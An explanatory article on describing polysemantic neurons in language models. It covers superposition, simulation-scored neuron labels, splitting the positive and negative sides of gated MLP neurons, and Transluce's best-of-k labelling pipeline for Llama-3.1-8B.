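# Multiple and sign-split descriptions of polysemantic neurons

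## What is a neuron description, and why might one neuron need several?

A neuron description, or *label*, is a short plain-language phrase, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words", for whatever makes one small component of a neural network respond. Training sets a language model's many numerical parameters but doesn't label its neurons, so people who want to know what a neuron does have to work it out afterwards. Since 2023 they have mostly used other language models, which read the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and propose a label. Researchers usually give each neuron exactly one label, which is enough if it responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons appear to respond to several.

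### The neuron and its activation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which processes every token on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP block as

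$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $\Delta h$ is what the block adds to it, and $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned during training. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately; in the original transformer, it replaced negative entries with zero.

The list in the middle, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, is the block's hidden layer, and each entry of it is a neuron. The hidden layer typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream, according to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model behind most of the early work on labels, has 307,200 neurons in all. For neuron number $j$ the arithmetic is

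$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \Delta h = \sum_j a_j v_j + b_2 ,$$

where $w_j$ is a row of $W_1$, $b_j$ an entry of $b_1$ and $v_j$ a column of $W_2$. The number $a_j$ is the neuron's activation at that token. The vector $v_j$ is its output vector, which is the same for every text; the activation only sets how much of it the block adds to the residual stream.

A neuron description can cover what raises the neuron's activation or what its output vector does to the rest of the computation. The labels in this literature mostly cover the first. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement of the first large labelling effort, gives an example of what such labels can leave out. The label "full stops" fits a neuron that activates on full stops whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

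### Neurons with more than one meaning

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it activates strongly on several things that a person would call unrelated. In the best-known example, a single neuron in an image model activates strongly on pictures of cats and on pictures of cars. Experiments on neurons of this kind did not support a shared theme such as sleekness, which *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers as an explanation. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL was thought to have a single meaning until *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presented evidence that it responds to multiple distinct concepts.

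Barez and colleagues define polysemanticity more strictly. Two distinct concepts must both produce large activations in the neuron, and changing those activations must change the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. A list of texts on which a neuron fires can establish only the first condition, so a pipeline that finds several meanings from such texts alone has not shown that the neuron meets the second.

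The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand fully. The hypothesis is that a model represents many more features of its input than it has neurons. With $d$ neurons, only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. If few features are present at once, the small overlaps between them do little harm. However, each neuron then lies partly along many feature directions, so "cat" and "car" can both raise the same neuron's activation. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has established this for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons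 for each feature to have its own. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, likewise warns against equating polysemanticity with its proposed explanation. For labelling, it matters only that the texts at the top of a neuron's list may have nothing to do with each other, whatever the cause.

### The pipeline that gives one label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, set the pattern that later pipelines modify. The models it used are long out of date, but its steps are still used. The steps below follow *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, with some detail from later users of the method.

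1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activations, and keep the 20 texts on which it activates most strongly. These are the exemplars.
2. Show exemplars to an explainer, in this case GPT-4, as tokens paired with activations, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label and some other texts to a simulator, again GPT-4. The simulator does not see the real activations. It predicts an activation for every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
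4. Correlate the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the method to models that read images as well as text. In its version of the scaling, the neuron's maximum activation becomes 10 and every negative value becomes 0, so the explainer receives no negative values. This loses little in GPT-2 XL, where activations hardly go below zero. In a gated MLP, activations can be large with either sign, so the scaling hides which inputs make the neuron strongly negative.

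The result of step 4 is the simulation score, an ordinary Pearson correlation. Write $s_t$ for the simulated activation at token $t$, $a_t$ for the real one, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ for their averages over all the tokens in the test texts. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}} .$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, the simulator only has to match the pattern of the activations, not their units.

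Bills and colleagues regarded ablation scoring as the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, relative to the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, and they found correlation a reasonable substitute.

The score depends on the simulator as well as the label. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator because the method needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface did not expose for GPT-4. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) keeps the correlation and the 0–10 scale but uses Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns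 more than the quality of the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) controls for this by training the same simulator with the label left blank and measuring its score.

By this measure, most of the 307,200 labels were poor. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. According to the Alignment Forum post, a short label captured more than half the variance for 5,203 neurons, which is under 2%. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores fell steeply when OpenAI turned to larger models.

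OpenAI's announcement offers polysemanticity as one possible reason. It acknowledges that the team asked for short labels even though "neurons may have very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly". A neuron might mix many distinct concepts, or it might represent a single concept that people have no word for. More labels would help only in the first case. The paper's list of contributions credits co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were "overly broad".

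### What goes wrong when one label covers two meanings

A neuron might activate equally often on the names of weekdays and on kitchen tools. An explainer with room for one short phrase can write "names of weekdays", which is true but leaves out half of what the neuron does. It can also name something all the exemplars share, such as "everyday nouns", but that label also covers thousands of words on which the neuron never fires. Precision and recall measure these two failures. Precision is the fraction of texts matching the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the fraction of the neuron's activations that the label fits. "Names of weekdays" has perfect precision but a recall of one half, while "everyday nouns" has perfect recall but very low precision.

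Real labels have both faults. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the labels from Bills and colleagues. They drew these at random from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" did not activate on "2003" in one test sentence but did activate in a sentence about the need to revamp a website. Another, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

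Polysemanticity may not explain all of these errors. The audit counted any activation above zero, so some of the misses may be weak activations rather than second meanings, and a label can also be wrong because the explainer guessed badly. The audit does show that a label with a simulation score of 0.8 can easily miss a meaning. Within the sample, the score had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the combined measure of precision and recall, but every label had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

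The reason lies in the test texts. Each score rests on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score suffers only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction $p$ of the corpus contains it, the chance of that is

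$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p ,$$

or half a percent when one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001. The same arithmetic protects a label that leaves a meaning out. Suppose that the weekday neuron reaches its very highest values on weekdays. The five top excerpts are then all about weekdays, kitchen tools are rare in random text, and "names of weekdays" can score close to 1.

Mixing in the top excerpts was deliberate, because neurons activate so rarely that random text alone gives a poor sample. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label at all, and that the authors still wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. The choice is reasonable for testing a pipeline, but it makes the score poor at detecting second meanings.

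Evaluations can also accept labels that are too vague. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) observes that most evaluations check only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures recall but ignores precision, so a label as vague as "English text" would pass.

The explainer could cover both meanings in one label, such as "weekdays or kitchen tools", and sometimes it does something similar. One label in the audit reads "verbs related to movement or running out of something". It did no better than the labels around it. The neuron failed to activate on a sentence about a fox evading capture and did activate on one about somebody who loves ice cream. A label with an "or" in it can in principle hold as much as two labels, but it gets a single score, so an accurate half can make up for an inaccurate one. The explainer also has to identify both meanings from one undivided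 pile of exemplars.

### Changing the unit, or changing the labels

One response to polysemanticity is to label features instead of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They hoped each feature would have one meaning and need one label. In this approach, the labelling pipeline still gives each unit one label.

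The alternative is to keep the neuron as the unit of analysis and give it several labels. Four different procedures can do this, and they do not all imply the same thing about the neuron.

| What the pipeline divides | What each label rests on | What the labels claim together |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity (the sign of the activation) | The most positive exemplars, or the most negative ones | One meaning on each side of zero |
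| Exemplar groups | One group of similar texts among the strongest exemplars | One meaning per group |
| Activation ranges | Exemplars from one band, such as weak or strong activations | A meaning that changes with the strength of the activation |
| Nothing (best-of-*k*) | The same exemplars every time | *k* guesses at a single meaning |

Best-of-*k* differs from the other cases because the variety in its descriptions comes from the explainer's sampling. The explainer reads the same exemplars *k* times and produces *k* different phrasings, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score. For the weekday neuron, the candidates might be "names of weekdays", "dates and times" and "words about schedules", which would look like a label set in a data file. If the exemplars do mix two meanings, some candidates may name one and some the other, so keeping only the top-scoring candidate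 can discard a second meaning that the explainer had already found.

The other three procedures do imply that a neuron has several meanings, which may be wrong. A pipeline that always sorts exemplars into five groups will produce five labels even for a neuron that responds only to weekdays. Pipelines can also combine the procedures. Transluce, an AI research organisation, splits each neuron by polarity and then runs best-of-*k* on each side, which reduces many candidates to one label for each sign.

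## Why does a neuron have a positive and a negative side?

Labelling a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Transluce does, makes sense only if both can be large. Negative activations can't be large in GPT-2 XL, but they can be in most current open models because those models use gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two numbers.

### Two readings, multiplied

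Where a standard neuron has one linear reading of the residual stream, a neuron in a gated MLP has two, and only one of them goes through the nonlinearity. Leaving out the index $j$ and the bias terms, which some gated models don't have anyway, the arithmetic is

$$g = w_g \cdot h, \qquad u = w_u \cdot h, \qquad a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Here $g$ is the gate reading and $u$ is the up reading. Like the standard block, this block then adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is the neuron's output vector.

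SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $x$ is very negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28 at $x \approx -1.28$. The gate therefore controls how much of $u$ gets through. Since $u$ is unbounded in both directions, the product can be large and positive or large and negative.

Shazeer proposed this design, SwiGLU, in 2020 because it improved transformer performance. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it, and says that why it works is still poorly understood in theory. Google's Gemma models use a variant with GELU, a similar curve, in place of SiLU. This raises the gate's lowest value to about −0.17 but doesn't otherwise affect the argument. The more recent Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are gated too, according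 to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026).

### The four sign combinations

Either reading can be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

| Gate reading $g$ | Up reading $u$ | SiLU($g$) | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1.28 | 3 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| −1.28 | −3 | −0.28 | 0.84 |

The last two rows use the gate reading at which SiLU is lowest, so they show the largest activation a negative gate can produce with an up reading of this size. At $g = -4$, the activation's magnitude would be only about 0.2. To reach −11.8 with a negative gate, $u$ would have to be about 42. So in practice, a strong activation of either sign requires a positive gate, and the sign of $u$ determines the sign of the activation.

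A little algebra shows which inputs drive each side. When $g$ is large and positive, SiLU($g$) is almost equal to $g$, so

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

The activation is strongly positive when $g+u$ outweighs $g-u$, which happens when $h$ points along $w_g + w_u$. It is strongly negative in the opposite case, when $h$ points along $w_g - w_u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same two directions, up to sign, from the gradient of the activation, $u\,w_g + g\,w_u$. They found that this prediction roughly matched the average gradient direction at high activations in 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

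They also describe the two directions as approximately orthogonal and give as the reason that $w_g$ and $w_u$ are, but that reason is incomplete. The dot product of $w_g + w_u$ and $w_g - w_u$ is $|w_g|^2 - |w_u|^2$, so the two directions are approximately orthogonal when $w_g$ and $w_u$ have similar lengths. In that case, we can't infer how strongly an input points along one direction from how strongly it points along the other, and the two sides of a neuron can respond to quite different texts. This is the main geometric argument for giving them separate labels.

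Two labels may still be too few, because each polarity combines two rows of the table. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that separates all four combinations. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens from its training corpus. For every neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and kept the 16 texts with the most extreme values for each combination.

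Their worked example is neuron 9634 in the last layer, whose output vector points towards the token "again". The gate reading is positive and the up reading negative in 67.7% of its activations, and these activations go as low as −5.12. The next word in the strongest of these texts is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both readings are positive, the activation reaches 3.48, but the texts have no obvious pattern, and the top two end in "door" and "volcanoes". The pattern is clear when both readings are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time. In these texts, "again" is often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once".

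Those last activations are positive but never exceed 1.58. A pipeline that collects the most positive exemplars would therefore list doors and volcanoes and miss "again". Even so, an activation of 1.58 requires a strong up reading, about −5.7 or lower, because SiLU cannot go below −0.28. Gerstner and Schütze picked this neuron because its weights were easy to read, so the example shows only that a polarity split can miss a meaning, not how often this happens.

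### When the negative side is nearly empty

GPT-2 has no second factor. Its activation is GELU($x$) = $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the single linear reading and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A GPT-2 neuron's negative activations all lie between about −0.17 and zero, but $x$ itself has no such limit. A pipeline that records values before the nonlinearity will find many strongly negative exemplars and can label them.

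*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives an example, neuron 2461 in layer 1 of a small GELU model with mostly zero weights that Drori trained on simple English stories. The neuron's value before the GELU averages −2.0. The most positive values, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The most negative, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mainly on "is" and "are".

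GELU passes the positive inputs on almost unchanged but reduces the negative ones to nearly zero, even though the negative ones are larger in magnitude. An input of 3.5 comes out as 3.5, while an input of −6.4 comes out as less than a billionth below zero, so the neuron adds practically nothing to the residual stream at "is" and "are". It adds slightly more at its average input of −2.0, where GELU gives about −0.05. The label "is and are" would fairly describe what pushes the neuron's input down, but those low inputs have almost no effect on its output.

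The weights suggest that the label might be partly accidental even as a description of the input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 input weights with the strongest effects and found that seven mattered mainly at commas and periods between clauses. They attribute much of the low reading on "is" and "are" to those seven weights, because the two words tend to come one or two tokens after such punctuation in this corpus.

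### How common is each side?

For gated models, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that large positive and large negative activations are "roughly equally common". They illustrate this with neuron 4865 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The distribution of its activations has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, and nearly all the large activations have a positive gate.

A single plotted neuron is weak evidence, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on transcoders adds some more. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of the learned features were close copies of single neurons. In a large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the typical matched neuron had two such copies, one for each sign. These features can only be zero or positive, so a transcoder needs two of them to reproduce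 a neuron that takes both positive and negative values. The result suggests that both sides affect the block's output enough to be worth reproducing. It doesn't establish that each side has its own meaning, although Shabalin and Piotrowski advise researchers to treat the two signs as "distinct semantic units".

An earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), studied OLMo and eleven other models and found many lopsided neurons. The table gives its six main case studies, with the cosine similarity between each neuron's two reading vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite).

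| Neuron (layer.number) | Token its output vector concerns | Cosine of $w_g$ and $w_u$ | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | "well" | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | "these" | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | "there" | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | "when" | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31.9634 | "again" | −0.72 | 5.12 | −3.48 |

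In five of the six neurons, one side reaches more than twice as far as the other. The directions of $w_g$ and $w_u$ partly explain this. If the two vectors overlap, their sum is longer than their difference, so the positive side tends to reach further. If they point in roughly opposite directions, the negative side does. Four of the neurons fit this pattern. The "there" neuron is lopsided even though its vectors barely overlap, and in the "again" neuron the side that reaches further is the opposite of the one predicted.

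The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Gerstner and Schütze chose six neurons from the last few layers for their unusually clear effects on particular tokens, and five of the six have reading vectors that overlap substantially. Across the models they studied, the overlap is close to zero for most neurons, so there is less reason to expect a typical neuron to favour one side.

Lopsided neurons are a problem for any pipeline that always writes one label per polarity. The strongest positive text for the "well" neuron stops at "Oh", just before ", well". The strongest negative text stops at "Seek to understand them more", just before "fully", and its activation is only a fifth as strong. An explainer given 20 of these weak negative texts will still produce a label, and readers won't be able to tell from the label how weak the activations were.

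### What a negative activation does to the output

Because the block adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, an activation of 11.8 adds 11.8 times the output vector $v$, and an activation of −11.8 subtracts the same amount. If adding $v$ makes some next word more likely, a negative activation makes it less likely. The two sides of a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, but their direct effects on the residual stream are always in opposite directions.

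A negative activation can promote a word rather than suppress it. The output vector of the "when" neuron points away from "when", so negative activations make that word more likely and positive activations make it less likely. One of the strongest negative activations comes at the end of "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text continues with "as soon as".

Which side counts as positive is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both $w_u$ and the output vector $v$ changes the sign of every activation, but since $(-a)(-v) = a\,v$, the model behaves exactly as before. The "again" neuron appears in the literature with both signs. Its extremes are 5.12 and −3.48 in the 2025 paper by Gerstner and Schütze, and 3.48 and −5.12 in their GLUScope paper, with the same texts on swapped sides. The flip doesn't change which texts fall on opposite sides or which effect goes with each. A polarity label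 is therefore safe to use only with the output vector in the same sign convention, which matters to anyone who plans to raise or lower the activation by hand.

### Two meanings, or one contrast?

When a pipeline gives a neuron one good label for each side, the neuron may represent two unrelated meanings, as we would expect from superposition, or a single contrast whose two ends the labels describe. A neuron that responded to the West Coast with one sign and to the East Coast with the other would be an example of a contrast.

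The second interpretation follows naturally from the roles of the two readings. The gate must be positive on both sides, so $w_g$ could pick out a shared context, with $w_u$ measuring where the input lies on some scale within it. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while $w_u$ and $v$ both correspond to the word "review". When the model expects a verb, evidence for "review" leads to more of it, and evidence against "review" pushes the word down further. They call this conditional enrichment. It is one of six classes, which depend on how the output vector lines up with each reading vector:

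| | $v$ lies along $w_g$, in either direction | $v$ is roughly at right angles to $w_g$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$v$ points the same way as $w_u$** | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| **$v$ points the opposite way to $w_u$** | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| **$v$ is roughly at right angles to $w_u$** | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Vectors count as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below -0.5. Conditional depletion is the opposite of conditional enrichment. When either end of the scale is present, the neuron pushes back towards the other end. In a proportional-change neuron, $w_u$ determines whether the neuron strengthens or weakens something that the gate has detected. All three classes fit the idea of a contrast in a shared context fairly well.

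The share of neurons in these classes depends on the model. In OLMo-7B, about 35% are conditional enrichment neurons, by Gerstner and Schütze's counts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Most of the other three quarters have an orthogonal output, and their weights give no particular reason to interpret the two sides as a contrast rather than as two separate meanings.

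Even where the weights suggest a contrast, the opposite side may not match a concept people could name. "Evidence against *review*" is a direction in the residual stream, and many kinds of text might produce activations in that direction. Gerstner and Schütze similarly suspect that, for the "again" neuron, the residual stream may end up near "minus again" as a side effect of superposition, for reasons unrelated to the word. The neuron would then have one meaning, and the inputs on its other side would have no meaning in common.

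The two sides are also not opposites in the everyday sense. Suppose $w_g = (1,0)$, $w_u = (0,1)$, and a concept lies along $(1,1)$. Gerstner and Schütze call this arrangement double checking, because two orthogonal reading vectors both respond to the same concept, and the neuron is strongly positive only if both readings are positive. The exact opposite of the concept, $(-1,-1)$, makes both readings negative, which produces a *weak positive* activation. The strong negative activations come from $(1,-1)$, where the gate reading is positive and the up reading is negative. The negative side of a double-checking neuron therefore contains texts that pass one check and fail the other, and it would be wrong to label it as the reverse of the positive concept.

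None of this settles which interpretation is right for a given neuron, since $w_g + w_u$ and $w_g - w_u$ can be at right angles even though both contain $w_g$. It is useful to check whether this shared $w_g$ part means anything. If the positive and negative exemplars share a context that is absent from texts with a negative gate, the labels probably describe two ends of a contrast. If the exemplars share nothing recognisable, the labels more likely describe two unrelated meanings. The two labels alone are not enough to make this comparison.

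Some broader evidence also suggests that signs carry meaning inside transformers. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) replaced every number in the final residual stream of four language models with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The models kept 56–94% of their accuracy, where a prediction counted as correct if the right next token was among the top five. Shuffling the signs among the positions reduced accuracy to zero.

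This supports labelling neurons only indirectly, because the experiment concerned entries of the residual stream, not neuron activations. Reversing the signs associated with a concept also suppressed it only when about 200 to 500 were reversed together. Nalagatla and colleagues could detect concepts from signs in the MLP's gate as well, but the gate's sign mostly determines whether a neuron can respond strongly at all, and the neuron's polarity depends on the up reading.

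Even after a neuron is split by sign, one side can still have several meanings. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations on one side of a neuron were about as easy to tell apart from another neuron's as one transcoder feature's were from another's. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart, and the activations on a single side fell into several coherent clusters.

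## How does Transluce label the two sides of every neuron?

Transluce has labelled both sides of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all, so Transluce's database holds 917,504 labels. Each side gets only one label, even if it responds to several things.

Transluce's pipeline, described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), follows the same outline as the one Bills and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL. It collects exemplars, an explainer writes a label from them, and a simulator scores the label. Most of Transluce's changes reduce the resources needed for each label, so that the pipeline can write many for each side of a neuron and keep the best.

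### Two sets of exemplars

The texts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and from 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large, filtered crawl of the web. The team used both because the model learned from web text first and from chat later, and a neuron might respond to either.

Transluce kept at most the first 95 tokens of each conversation, including the 30-token standard header of a Llama chat. From web pages, it took 65-token stretches and put the same header in front, so that the model would process them as a user's message. If a neuron responds only after more context than this, these exemplars won't show that response.

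Transluce makes two lists of texts for each neuron because neurons in a gated MLP can have large activations of either sign. One list ranks texts by their highest activation on any token, and the other by their lowest. A single token is therefore enough to put a text on a list, and in principle the same text can be on both.

The team also divided the corpus into three equal parts and made separate lists of exemplars from each. The explainer writes candidate labels based on exemplars from the first part. The team uses exemplars from the second to choose among those labels, and can use the third to test the chosen label on texts that weren't used to write or choose it.

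### Twenty-five attempts at each label

The explainer sees 10 to 20 exemplars from one side of the neuron. Bills and colleagues gave their explainer a list of tokens, each with its activation. Choi and colleagues keep the text intact and put double curly brackets around the tokens with the strongest activations, at least three in every prompt. This discards the exact values, but it led to better-scoring labels, probably because the text is easier to read.

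For an explainer without special training, the prompt also contains one worked example, drawn from a pool of 19 made-up neurons with known answers. The fine-tuned explainer that wrote the database's labels got no worked examples. Giving the untrained explainer more than one example lowered the scores, and so did asking it to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidate descriptions too similar to each other. They note that this can't fully explain the effect of extra examples, which lower the scores even when the explainer writes only one candidate.

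The variety matters because the pipeline uses best-of-*k*. For the database, the explainer wrote 25 candidates for each side, and the one with the highest simulation score became the label. Here are five candidates for the positive side of neuron 8883 in layer 31:

| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
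| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| "Specific delimited terms", mostly technical | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The best label describes a single pattern in the spelling of the exemplars, which have no topic in common. They include a notice to shareholders in capitals, a Russian sentence about data sets, a bug report marked "NOTABUG" and an Italian sentence about black holes. Judged by topic alone, the neuron would look thoroughly polysemantic. The candidate label about "delimited terms" seems to describe the curly brackets.

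Each of the 25 prompts for one side contains a fresh sample of exemplars, so the prompts differ slightly. If a side mixes two meanings, this variation makes a rejected description more likely to cover the meaning that the chosen one leaves out.

To score a candidate, the simulator predicts the activation at every token of 25 texts from the second part of the corpus: the 20 strongest exemplars for that side and 5 random texts. The random texts penalise broad labels, which would lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

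### How much does extra sampling help?

Choi and colleagues measured this on 2,000 random neurons, both sides, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the explainer. The average score of the best candidate rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly. A power law fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates also predicted the averages for 26 to 50. Such a curve has the form

$$s(k) \approx s_\infty - c\,k^{-\beta},$$

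where $s_\infty$ is the level that the average score approaches and $c$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

They don't explain why the curve has this shape, but a simple model produces it. Suppose each attempt at a given side has a probability $q$ of yielding a good label. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-q)^k$. If $q$ were 0.2 for every side, 25 attempts would all fail only 0.4% of the time, and further sampling would be almost pointless. If instead the sides differ, with $q$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

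$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^k\,dq = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which falls as a power of $k$. On this account, the slow gains at large $k$ come from sides for which good labels are rare. If a side mixes two topics and no short phrase covers both, further attempts won't produce one, and that would lower $s_\infty$.

### Training the simulator and the explainer

With 25 candidates and 25 test texts, each label requires 625 simulations, or more than 570 million for the whole database. A large general-purpose model would have been too slow and expensive, so Transluce fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, given a label and a text.

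Training this simulator required accurate labels, but the team needed a simulator to tell which labels were accurate, so they worked in two rounds. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidate labels for both sides of 2,109 neurons. They then used it to rank the candidates for 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the second simulator on the top-ranked ones.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, and the team then fine-tuned it to produce the best one directly, a step called distillation. With 50 candidates, the distilled model reaches a score that the original would need 150 to reach. The distilled model wrote all the labels in the database. The team then used its labels for 8,000 neurons to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer, which scored slightly higher than the distilled model, but they had too few GPUs to relabel the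 database with it.

This training is somewhat circular, because the explainer learns to write labels that the simulator scores highly, and the simulator learned from labels that an earlier version of the explainer wrote. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may have picked up links between wording and activations that no person would see, and so may give high scores to labels that give a reader little information.

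Writing the candidate descriptions cost $15,951 in API fees, and scoring them took 2,891 GPU-hours, which cost $5,174. The total is about $0.046 per neuron, or $0.023 per label. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the exemplars and training the models.

### How good are the labels?

The main test compares the pipeline's labels with those of a human expert. Four people tried the task, and the best scorer, who was one of the paper's authors, labelled 100 random neurons. For each neuron, the team picked one polarity at random and showed the annotator the explainer's exemplars for that side. The annotator could score a draft with the simulator and revise it, and spent 3.6 minutes and wrote about three drafts per neuron. For both the human and the pipeline, the team took the label that scored best on the second part of the corpus and tested it on the third.

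| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels | Neurons on which the automated label scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted 70B model | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is a check on the circularity, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had no training on the pipeline's labels and followed the prompt that Bills and colleagues had used. The automated labels still score higher, though by less, and the statistical evidence is much weaker (*p* = 0.02, against 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the first row). The pipeline also had an advantage, with 25 candidates against about three human drafts. The result is good evidence that the pipeline can match a careful person at writing one label for one side, but nobody in the test had to describe both sides of the same neuron.

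The two rows also show how much the score depends on the simulator, since the same labels score 0.61 with one and 0.38 with the other. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL averaged 0.151. In most layers of that model the most common scores were close to 0, while in Llama they are close to or above 0.5. It is hard to say how far Transluce improved on OpenAI's labels, because the model, the texts, the mix of test exemplars and the simulator all changed at once.

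Choosing the best of 25 candidates could also inflate the scores, since the winner may have scored well partly by luck on the texts used to choose it. This effect is small, as scores on fresh texts differed by only 0.04 on average in a sample of 100 neurons.

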